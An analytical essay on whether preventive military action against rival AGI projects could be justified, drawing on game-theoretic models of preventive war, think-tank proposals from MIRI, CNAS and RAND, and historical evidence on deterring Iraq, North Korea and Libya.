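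Members of the coalition would normally begin with sanctions, trade restrictions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage a forbidden project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. These measures could apply to both members and non-members. MIRI's researchers have kept the option of an attack that Yudkowsky's article proposed, but have added published limits, inspections and milder penalties. Unlike Iraq, which could not learn this from the White House strategy of 2002, a government would know in advance what could bring an attack and how to avoid one.

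Enforcement would be hardest against the coalition's leading members. The United States and China together could put great pressure on a small country that refused to join. If one of them broke the agreement, the other might have to attack a nuclear power. Whether such an attack is worth the risk depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Suppose that a strike carried a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. Counting only expected deaths, the strike would make sense if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks extinction very likely, so he could easily conclude that a strike would achieve this. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could not, even if they expected the strike to remove the danger entirely.

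### What Stokes recommended

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China. Stokes is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific programme and worked on national security in the Obama administration.

He is much less certain about AGI than Aschenbrenner. He takes no position on whether it will arrive, but assumes that it is imminent or already exists in order to think through the consequences. He finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is "not the North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is for Silicon Valley. He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would have to find valuable tasks for it and perform them more cheaply than by other means, which he thinks could sometimes prove unworkable.

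Stokes identifies five ways AGI could change the balance of power, and discusses the limits of each: economic growth, control over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political upheaval. He bases his case for being ready to intervene on both capability and loss of control, but he does not need to assume that China's leaders are reckless or that one breakthrough would make them immune to retaliation.

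TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes several of Stokes's options for a country whose rival is about to build AGI or already has it. The trailing state could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" with infiltrators or cyberattacks, and Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. His "final option" is to use missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous choice and the most likely to cause escalation. He includes strikes made before China had AGI, which would be preventive. Since he writes of "the leading state", China could use the same options if America were ahead.

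One of his nine recommendations is to hold a scenario exercise, in which officials would play out an imagined crisis to learn when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. He also wants Washington to set up diplomatic channels with China in which AGI is on the agenda, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He argues that China's own alleged theft of American technology would justify stealing it. None of the nine recommendations is to bomb anything, and his recommendation to prepare to steal AGI is firmer than anything he writes about strikes.

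Still, at an online event on 3 September 2026, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify measures such as bombing. The government would also have to work out which facilities to hit, with what weapons, and how great the risk of a general war would be. Armed forces plan for many wars that their governments hope never to fight, but planning a strike makes it easier to order.

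The South China Morning Post fairly reported that Stokes had urged Washington to "consider" military strikes. TechRadar left "consider" out of its headline, though its article also described the milder options. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, presented the option as a proposal and described criticism of it as widespread. Neither the headline nor the database entry mentioned that Stokes had also recommended diplomacy with China.

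William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, warned that strikes on data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He said that attacking them because of how China "might or might not" use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness". His criticism applies to any preventive strike on an AI project, however carefully officials rehearse it.

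Stokes's analysis gives Hartung some support. He points out that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable", meaning there may be no clear moment when China gets it and no reliable way for outsiders to tell. A president might then order a strike too late to matter, or against a data centre that was nowhere near producing AGI. TechRadar added that if America may bomb Chinese data centres to protect itself, China could claim the same right against American ones.

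The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said China "will not let this fantasy succeed". It noted that Kurt Campbell, who co-founded the think tank CNAS, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and warned that people moving between CNAS and government might carry the idea into official policy. It also argued that the world's digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

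The Global Times accurately accused CNAS of openly discussing strikes, but then wrote as though Stokes had advocated them. It called for international cooperation without mentioning that he had recommended diplomatic channels. Still, its reaction is evidence of how a Chinese audience may hear such proposals. A Chinese official may see the scenario exercise as the first stage of planning an attack, even if an American official sees it as a precaution.

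### Can the writing create the danger?

Critics of these writings object that describing AI as a struggle for survival may help to turn it into one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, American policymakers came to hear that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. Together these ideas suggested that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from getting there first. In November 2024, the top recommendation of a commission that advises Congress on China was a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

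Chinese officials can read these writings. Stokes finds that AGI is not yet the central aim of China's AI developers, and Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to make an enormous effort once it "wakes up" to the technology. An American plan to win a decisive military advantage could help prompt that effort. China might then speed up its own work or prepare to sabotage America's, and American writers would take either response as proof that they had been right about the race.

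The best reply is that the danger comes from the technology and from governments' interests, and would exist even if nobody wrote about it. In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the race between the United States and China as a game. He began with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperation. In his model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

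An example with invented numbers shows why. Each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 1 point if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Sabotage therefore earns a country 4 points instead of 3 against a peaceful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a rival that sabotages it. It is the better choice in both cases, and either government can work this out on its own.

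But the 4 points depend on how much each government believes it would gain by stopping the other. If AGI brings only a modest advantage and sabotage may provoke retaliation, a lone saboteur might get 2 points instead. Each government then does best by matching its rival's choice. With these numbers, a government should sabotage its rival only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

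Writers can influence both beliefs. Aschenbrenner's claim that a short lead would be "utterly decisive" makes stopping a rival seem more valuable, while Stokes's doubts that dominance would be automatic make it seem less so. Public discussion of strikes may lead the other side to expect an attack. The reply therefore answers the claim that these writers invented the danger, but it does not show that their words are harmless. Stokes's exercise could also reduce the danger if officials learned from it that a strike would fail or cause a war they could not limit, and if China did not mistake the rehearsal for a decision to strike.

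| Text | Actor feared | Ground | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | China; also North Korea and Iran | Mainly capability | Win the race, then offer China a deal |
| Amodei's essays, 2024–2026 | China and other autocracies; later also democratic governments and AI companies | Mainly capability; later more concern about AI improving itself | Chip controls and a democratic lead; by September 2026, pacing and global cooperation |
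| Yudkowsky's article and MIRI's draft agreement | Anyone training very powerful AI | Loss of control | A worldwide halt, enforced by military attack as a last resort |
| CNAS | China, if it is close to AGI or has it | Capability and loss of control, both with limits | Diplomacy, a scenario exercise on intervention, and preparation to steal AGI technology |

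## How much does the case for attacking depend on an undeterrable enemy?

A government can have a reason to attack early even when its rival is cautious, wants to survive and takes threats seriously. Supporters of war with Iraq argued that threats would not restrain Saddam Hussein. Such a claim adds little to the case for an attack that is likely to work with few losses, but most of the case may depend on it when the attacker would suffer heavy losses.

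### War between sensible governments

Wars destroy things that both sides could have kept. Suppose two governments agree that one of them would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war over a province. If they split the province's revenue 70 to 30 instead, each gets about what it could expect from fighting, without the deaths or the expense. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that rational governments may still fail to reach such a settlement, for two main reasons. The first is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. The second is a commitment problem. Nobody can force governments to keep their promises, so a settlement that both prefer to war collapses if one of them will later gain by breaking it.

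Preventive war arises from a commitment problem like the one that would stop Russia from trusting an American promise about superintelligence. A rising country's neighbour can foresee that it will have to concede more later, when fighting will be a worse option. The most the rising country can offer now is everything in dispute, and that may not make up for what the neighbour will lose later. If the neighbour expects to lose enough power compared with the damage a war would do to it, it does better by attacking now.

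The governments in Fearon's model understand each other's motives perfectly, and both want to avoid the costs of war. The declining one "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. Fearon's example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Saddam had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, he would not have invaded the United States, but he would have controlled enough oil to push up the price, whatever his longer-term intentions. Fearon thinks the United States fought to prevent that. On this account, Washington had a reason to fight Saddam whether or not threats could restrain him.

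The declining country has a commitment problem too. If it could commit itself to fighting later rather than giving in, it would have less reason to attack early, because its rival could not exploit the shift in power.

A rising country can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, when a state gained territory, the other powers expected it to let them make gains too. But a concession can also shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they did not trust him to stop there, and this led to a war that both governments had wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) argues that one basic mechanism underlies all the commitment problems that Fearon describes.

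Fearon does not claim that fear of decline usually causes wars by itself. In 1914 the growth of Russia's army alarmed German leaders, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Yet the Germans seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much more willing to risk a war that also had other causes, including misjudgements about who was bluffing.

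### When nobody can tell whether the rival is arming

In Fearon's model, everybody knows that the shift in power is coming. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro changed this assumption in *Known Unknowns*, a 2014 article. They pointed out that most large and rapid shifts come from a government's decision to invest in weapons. If its rivals could see the decision and would find a preventive war worthwhile, the government would expect to be attacked and would not build the weapons. Proponents of MAIM hope for this kind of peace.

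Peace is less secure when a government can hide its investment in a weapon. It may try to finish the weapon before anyone notices, and rivals who fear this may attack on weak evidence. Debs and Monteiro concluded that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely governments are to launch it against countries that are not arming. A country that expects an effective attack has little to gain from a secret programme, so a suspicious rival that strikes anyway may well find none. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

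In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how to handle a similar uncertainty in AI. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage argues that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Debs and Monteiro's result supports Kreps on openness, since visible projects are less likely to provoke mistaken attacks, but it does not support going faster.

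### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers helps separate the effect of a shift in power from the effect of an undeterrable enemy.

Two countries dispute a prize that is worth 1 to its holder in each of two periods. One country is declining, and it would win a war now with probability *p1* and a war later with probability *p2*. The winner keeps the prize from then on. War does the declining country *c* worth of harm, whether it wins or loses.

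If it attacks now, it can expect 2 × *p1* − *c*. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period it can fight, which is worth *p2* − *c*, or give in and get nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + max(*p2* − *c*, 0), where "max" means the larger of the two numbers.

Let *p1* be 0.9 and *p2* be 0.1, so the country would almost certainly win a war today and almost certainly lose one later. If war costs 0.3, attacking is worth 1.5 and waiting is worth 1, so the country attacks. If war costs 0.9, attacking is worth 0.9, so it waits. It attacks whenever war costs less than 0.8. Nobody in the example is reckless, and the worst the rival will ever do is take the prize.

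Now suppose that there is also a chance *r* that the rival, once armed, causes a catastrophe. It might use its weapon in spite of every threat, or lose control of an AI. The catastrophe would cost the declining country *L*, and an attack now would remove a share *s* of the risk. Attacking then gains an extra *s* × *r* × *L* compared with waiting, so it pays if *s* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c* − 0.8. If *L* is 10, or five times the value of holding the prize throughout, the results are:

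| Cost of attacking (*c*) | Risk needed if the attack removes all of the danger (*s* = 1) | Risk needed if it removes a fifth of the danger (*s* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | None |
| 0.9 | Above 1% | Above 5% |
| 3 | Above 22% | No risk is high enough |

When the attack costs 0.3, the declining country attacks even a perfectly deterrable rival. At 0.9 it needs some doubt about deterrence, though slight doubt is enough if the attack is sure to work. A cost of 3 is equivalent to a 30 per cent chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe itself. At that cost, the country should attack only if disaster is fairly likely, and even certain disaster would not justify an attack that removed only a fifth of the danger. So the claim that the enemy is undeterrable matters most when an attack is costly, and the decision then depends on *r* and *s*.

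Both *r* and *s* are hard to estimate. Few leaders have ever controlled nuclear weapons and none has controlled a superintelligence, so there is little evidence for estimating *r*. *s* is uncertain because an attacker may miss hidden sites, and the target may rebuild, as Iraq tried to do after Israel bombed Osirak. An attack could even make *s* negative if it persuaded a hesitant rival to build the weapon and use it sooner.

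The three grounds for calling an opponent undeterrable affect different variables in the calculation. A reckless leader raises *r*, and so does an AI that its makers may lose control of. A rival that is undeterrable by capability, because its AI protects it from retaliation, lowers *p2*. In the example, lowering *p2* from 0.1 to zero makes no difference, because a country that expects to lose nine times out of ten already gives in. How long the loss lasts matters more. Fearon's model has no final period. If the declining country values each period at 90 per cent of the one before, holding the prize for ever is worth 10. Attacking is then worth 9 − *c* and waiting is still worth 1, so the country attacks whenever *c* is below 8, instead of only when it is below 0.8.

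This is why someone who expects a permanent strategic monopoly can argue for an attack with severe consequences without claiming that the rival's leaders are mad or reckless. That person has to show that AI would give one state lasting power over all the others.

### The one percent doctrine

Dick Cheney, vice-president under George W. Bush, dealt with the difficulty of knowing *r* by lowering the standard of proof. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported a meeting in November 2001 about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had been in contact with al-Qaeda. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a one per cent chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were certain. Suskind argued that this attitude shaped much of what the administration did afterwards, including in Iraq.

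Cheney was right that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify action. In the worked example, a risk just above 1 per cent is enough if an attack costs 0.9 and removes the danger completely. But treating a 1 per cent risk as a certainty gives the same answer whatever the attack costs. If the attack costs 3 and the risk is 1 per cent, attacking is worth −1.2 and waiting 0.9. A government that treated the risk as certain would value waiting at −9, attack, and end up 2.1 worse off than if it had waited.

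The doctrine is easier to defend for less drastic responses. Questioning two scientists, watching their bank accounts or pressing Pakistan to detain them would make sense even at a risk of 1 per cent or less. Invading a country is harder to justify at that risk, and it creates dangers of its own, many of them more likely than 1 per cent. A government that treated all those dangers as certain too would have no way to choose between attacking and waiting.

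The doctrine could still justify an attack with a high *c* if one assumed a larger catastrophe. If *c* is 3 and the attack would remove the danger, a 1 per cent risk is enough once *L* is above 220. Writers on superintelligence can easily reach such figures, because human extinction or permanent tyranny would be worse than almost anything else. Fearon's chapter in the 2025 volume warns against arguing like this without limits. He compares it to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI may have any power that the laws of physics allow, he writes, the dire threats are endless and there is no protection against them. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would not make sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such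 power.

Yudkowsky accepts roughly the conclusion that Fearon presents as absurd, so the comparison will not change his mind. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to bomb a rival's project because of a small chance of disaster while continuing a similar project at home.

### What would make an attack on an AI project more likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered the same trade-offs for AGI. RAND published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It assumes for the sake of argument that technical progress continues and asks what governments would then do. Four variables determine how strong the pressure to attack becomes:

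1. **The expected shift in the balance of power.** In the worked example this is the fall from *p1* to *p2*, together with how long it lasts.
2. **The effectiveness of preventive action.** An attack that only delays a rival has a low *s*.
3. **The cost of preventive action.** This is *c*, and it includes the danger of escalation.
4. **The belief that conflict is inevitable.** Leaders may expect a war, or expect the rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger.

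Only the belief that conflict is inevitable is about how the enemy will behave, and it could be true even if the enemy's leader can be deterred. Even a perfectly cautious government might make harsh demands if nobody could resist them.

Fearon's 2025 chapter is mainly about the size of the shift in power. He doubts that AGI would let any country conquer or dictate to a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can therefore hold out against a stronger opponent, and Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than anyone else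 cares about removing him. Nuclear weapons thus make it more believable that a declining country would fight later rather than give in, so it has less need to fight now.

Fearon also doubts that AGI could deliver the disarming strike or near-perfect missile defence that Aschenbrenner and others foresee. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so even an AGI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

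Fearon's argument is strongest against the claim that a government could be confident of disarming a nuclear rival. It is less convincing on timing, because many of his countermeasures take years to build, and the writers who most fear superintelligence expect military technology to change faster than that. He accepts that AGI could weaken today's nuclear forces and set off a dangerous arms race to restore them. He also considers leaders reckless enough to try a first strike, but suggests little beyond making nuclear forces harder to destroy.

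Attacks look less likely to work against a great power than against a country with a single reactor. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Like Stokes, its author doubts that there would be a clear moment to attack. That matters because, as the political scientist Jack Levy finds, limited shifts in power are most likely to prompt preventive action when they cross an important military threshold, most clearly the acquisition of nuclear weapons.

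The cost of attacking depends on the method. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter of the 2025 volume, expects large wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how much they would cost. He worries more about small or hidden attacks. Hacking a training run costs little compared with a missile strike, and a victim that can't identify the attacker has nobody to punish. Mueller points out that if an attack costs little enough, a government has little reason not to try it, even when the chance of success is tiny. Threats of equal retaliation may not help, because a country that is losing the race might accept damage to its own weaker AI industry in exchange for damage to the leader's. The argument for covert sabotage can therefore hold even if the enemy is deterrable, as the argument for an attack costing 0.3 did in the worked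 example. But a small attack can grow into a large war, and an estimate of *c* that leaves out that risk is too low.

As for inevitability, Mueller notes that Chinese leaders may not want to attack American projects at all. They might let the Americans make the breakthrough, then steal or copy it and expect to put it to better use. Sabotage would set back that plan, though spying would help it. He also finds it odd that people who predict dramatic technological change often assume that hostility between America and China will not change. Root got mixed results when he extended his game between the two countries. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike made the rivalry less stable. Adding risks that accumulate for both players, such as misuse or AI systems that do not do what their makers intend, could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI.

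Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. They base this on an analysis of three scenarios, and there has been no earlier race to AGI to check it against. By contrast, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, uses Fearon's 1995 article to argue that hidden information and especially the commitment problem create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Fearon's model can support either view, because it shows when a rational government would attack but not how likely those conditions are.

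Burdette and Demelash also find that a government is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, contrary to the usual view that the country that is behind attacks the leader. A country that has AGI and expects its rivals to catch up also faces a loss of relative power. Its military advantage over them may never be as large again, and it knows from experience what AGI can do. A country that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent to stop something that might never arrive. If this is right, the United States has to worry about its own temptation to strike as well as China's.

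In their view, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) inferred that persuading politicians of AI's enormous power could make war more likely, though he did not think this settled whether to keep them uninformed. Mueller likewise argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than what it can actually do, and he advises the leading country not to oversell its military potential. He admits that the US government would struggle to follow this advice, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors.

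Governments can also make attacks less attractive by making them less effective. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres if AGI turns out to require enormous amounts of compute. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts similar resilience at the centre of American strategy, in place of winning the race or slowing it. Such protection conflicts with MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to wreck each other's projects. Mueller recognises that a country that protects its data centres gives its enemies less reason to attack them now, but also removes the vulnerability that might have reassured those enemies about the future.

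## Were the states called rogue in fact deterred?

Supporters of the rogue-state argument predicted that threats would not restrain certain leaders once they had chemical or nuclear weapons. Whether that prediction was right depends on what the threats were meant to stop: using the weapons, starting smaller conflicts such as border wars and terrorist attacks, or building the weapons at all. Iraq, North Korea and Libya mostly did not use their worst weapons against enemies who could retaliate in kind. But they started many smaller conflicts, and all three worked on nuclear weapons despite American hostility.

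### Kuwait

Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 was the favourite evidence that nobody could deter him. Two political scientists who opposed the coming war with Iraq, Mearsheimer and Walt (2002), in *Can Saddam Be Contained?*, thought it proved nothing of the kind. (They published a shorter version, *An Unnecessary War* (2003), in the magazine *Foreign Policy* shortly before American troops went in.)

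By Mearsheimer and Walt's account, eight years of war with Iran had badly damaged Iraq's economy. Kuwait refused to lend Iraq $10 billion or cancel its war debts, and it pumped more oil than its quota allowed, which lowered the price Iraq got for its own oil. Saddam then sounded out the American ambassador, April Glaspie. She told him that Washington had "no opinion" on his border disagreement with Kuwait, and the State Department said the United States had no special commitment to defend the country. Mearsheimer and Walt conclude that deterrence "was never tried" over Kuwait, and so did not fail there.

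Later research makes Saddam look more fearful and less well informed. Chardell (2023) argues that he expected about five years of unchecked American power after the Cold War, and believed that the United States and Israel would use that time to destabilise his regime. Kuwait's overproduction of oil persuaded Iraqi leaders that the Kuwaiti royal family had joined the plot. The historian Amatzia Baram, whose remarks appear in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), said Saddam was confident that his army could fight the Americans to a standstill and that they would leave early to avoid casualties. If Baram is right, Saddam had already taken American intervention into account, and a sterner answer from Glaspie might not have stopped him.

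Washington threatened Saddam once his army was in Kuwait, but he did not withdraw. Schelling called this kind of threat compellence, because it is meant to make an opponent undo something he has already done. Strategists generally think compellence is harder than deterrence, since the opponent has to back down in public. Mearsheimer and Walt add that many Western experts also expected a long fight, and that by mid-February 1991, after weeks of bombing, Saddam was looking for a way out.

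Saddam's way of governing made such mistakes likely. Kevin Woods, a retired US Army colonel who studied the captured Iraqi records, told The Washington Institute that Saddam wanted intelligence reports without analysis, and that his advisers were wary of giving him sound advice. But he did react to threats he understood. When he moved troops to the Kuwaiti border again in 1994, he knew what the American army could do to his, and he quickly backed down after the United States reinforced its forces there.

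### Why Iraq did not use chemical weapons in 1991

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and against its Kurdish population in the 1980s. It still had large stocks of them when the Gulf War began in January 1991, but did not use them against the American-led coalition or Israel.

President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam in a letter dated 5 January, which the White House released a week later in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (1991). Bush wrote that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, destroying Kuwait's oil fields or attacking coalition members through terrorists. When Secretary of State James Baker presented the letter in Geneva, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, refused to deliver it. Baker also warned him that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, America would aim to eliminate the regime as well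 as free Kuwait.

It is unclear whether any of this reached Saddam. Iraqi officials could have read the letter in the news, but *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013) reports that after his capture he claimed not to have known that Baker's threats concerned chemical weapons.

The usual explanation for Saddam's restraint is that he feared nuclear retaliation. Mearsheimer and Walt cite Aziz and Iraq's head of military intelligence, who both said so afterwards. David Palkki, who also worked on the captured records, found that Saddam took the danger seriously. His National Interest article, *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*, describes Iraqi officials practising mass evacuations of Baghdad and other cities. But Palkki also found that Saddam thought the Americans might use nuclear weapons in the war over Kuwait whether or not he used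 chemical weapons.

A threat deters a leader from an act only to the extent that he thinks the act makes the threatened punishment more likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Saddam put the chance of a nuclear attack at 20 per cent if he did not use his chemical weapons and 25 per cent if he did. He would have been terrified of a nuclear attack, but the American threat would have given him only a small extra reason for restraint.

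Baker's threat to remove the regime has the same weakness. According to Palkki, Saddam believed that Washington had wanted to topple him since the late 1970s. Bush had written in the letter that the "future of Iraq" was at issue unless Iraq left Kuwait completely. Buch and Sagan argue that a threat to overthrow Saddam whether or not he used chemical weapons could not have deterred him from using them. They also point out that he set fire to the oil fields, although Bush had forbidden this in the same sentence as the use of chemical weapons.

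Technical problems do not explain Saddam's restraint either. In January 1991 the head of Iraq's weapons programmes told him that the chemical and biological weapons were ready, and Iraqi missiles could reach Israel and Saudi Arabia.

Buch and Sagan conclude that Saddam was saving these weapons to stop the coalition from marching on Baghdad and to deter its members and Israel from using similar weapons. In a recorded meeting in mid-January 1991, he named Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities" as targets, to be attacked only if there was "a great necessity". He also planned for someone else to give the order if he was cut off or killed. Later, as a prisoner, he said that nobody had threatened Iraq's sovereignty in 1991 and that he "would have been called stupid" for using the weapons in any other circumstances. He had reasons to make himself sound sensible by then, but the recording supports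 his account.

Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, none with chemical warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists, General Avihu Ben-Nun, who commanded the Israeli air force, said after the war that Saddam had not used chemical weapons against Israel only because he feared its response. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tested that view against the Iraqi records and found that American and Israeli deterrence had played only a minimal role. Palkki takes a middle view, that deterrence worked, but for several reasons at once, and that no single American policy deserves the credit.

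Baker's warning therefore deserves less credit than American officials gave it, but the records still describe a ruler who weighed consequences and kept chemical weapons for an emergency. The White House claimed in 2002 that rogue leaders treated such weapons as weapons of choice. Saddam did treat them that way against Iranians and Kurds, who could not reply in kind, but not against the United States and Israel. Mearsheimer and Walt had predicted that he would use them against America only if his survival was in danger. If they were right, invading Iraq to overthrow him was the most likely way to provoke the attack that the invasion was supposed to prevent.

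### What Saddam wanted a bomb for

Mearsheimer and Walt also argued that the United States could contain Saddam even if he acquired nuclear weapons. They said he could not use them for blackmail, because carrying out the threat would provoke American nuclear retaliation. If he seized Kuwait again and threatened a nuclear attack on anyone who tried to expel him, he would have to withdraw or die, and they thought he would withdraw.

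Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, found evidence in the captured records of a different danger, that Saddam wanted a bomb in the late 1970s and early 1980s so that he could fight a long conventional war against Israel. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) reports that he told military officials in 1978 that if Arab armies advanced, Israel would threaten them with its atomic bomb, and without a bomb of their own they would have to stop. If Iraq had one, each side's bomb would cancel the other's. The Arabs could then use their larger armies and greater tolerance for casualties to retake the Golan Heights and perhaps the West Bank. The same piece quotes him in a private meeting in March 1979 calling this a "patient war" and saying, "we only want one weapon".

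These remarks don't fully support either side of the 2002 debate. Saddam thought he could not attack Israel without nuclear weapons of his own, so he could clearly be deterred. But he wanted the bomb so that Israel's nuclear weapons would no longer restrain him. Strategists call the general problem the stability–instability paradox. When two countries are each afraid to start a nuclear war, one of them may feel safer starting a smaller one.

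Mearsheimer and Walt did not fully answer this. They dealt mostly with threats to use nuclear weapons first, which are hard to believe from a country that would be destroyed in return. Under Saddam's plan, Iraq would have threatened only to retaliate if Israel used a nuclear weapon, which is much more believable. Condoleezza Rice, later George W. Bush's national security adviser, also missed the possibility that a bomb could help its owner without being used when she wrote in 2000 that any Iraqi weapons of mass destruction would be "unusable".

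The plan was also amateurish. Saddam did not work out how to supply a large army so far from home, or whether Syria and Jordan would take part. Nor did he explain why Israel would see an assault on the Golan as a limited war instead of the start of an invasion. The remarks also date from two decades before the American invasion. By 2002, as Mearsheimer and Walt wrote, Iraq's army was a "pale shadow" of the force that had lost in 1991. The records therefore support the fear of an Iraqi bomb, but they are weak evidence that the United States needed to invade in 2003. They also badly weaken the claim that Saddam was undeterrable. The best reason for preventing an Iraqi bomb was that it would have given Saddam more freedom to attack his neighbours, even though he could be deterred.

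### North Korea and Libya

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006 and had tested five more by September 2017. It has never used one in war, and it has not invaded South Korea since the armistice of 1953. In 2017, however, its agents apparently used a chemical weapon outside of war, killing Kim Jong Un's half-brother with the nerve agent VX at an airport in Malaysia.

Threats have been less successful at preventing smaller attacks. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied responsibility. That November its artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. Nuclear weapons may have made North Korea bolder, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because before it had them it sent commandos to kill South Korea's president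 in 1968 and its agents blew up an airliner in 1987.

North Korea also helped Syria build a nuclear reactor. The White House had feared that a rogue state would secretly pass its weapons to terrorists. Nobody has shown that North Korea did this, but it took a large risk by giving another hostile government the means to make plutonium.

In December 2003, by contrast, Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya announced that it would give up its chemical weapons and its nuclear programme, and it let American and British experts remove the equipment. Bush administration officials gave much of the credit to the invasion of Iraq nine months earlier. But fear may have hastened a deal that Gaddafi already wanted. Libya had been looking for a way out of sanctions since the 1990s, its nuclear programme had made little progress, and in October 2003 Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge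 parts to it. In return for disarming, the United States lifted its sanctions on Libya and restored relations.

Gaddafi's earlier conduct is poor evidence that threats deterred him. American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986, after a Libyan-backed attack on a Berlin nightclub. Two years later a Libyan agent helped blow up Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people.

In 2011, eight years after Gaddafi agreed to disarm, NATO aircraft supported the rebels who overthrew and killed him. North Korea's government said the lesson was that Libya should never have disarmed. Buch and Sagan thought that Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, might keep some of his chemical weapons for the same reason. A ruler has less reason to give up a weapon if he expects his enemies to try to overthrow him even after he disarms.

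### How much so few cases can prove

North Korea is the only one of these three countries that ever had a nuclear weapon. The evidence about how nuclear-armed "rogue" leaders behave is therefore limited to Kim Jong Il and Kim Jong Un over roughly 20 years. Including Mao, whom some American officials feared in a similar way, would still leave very few leaders.

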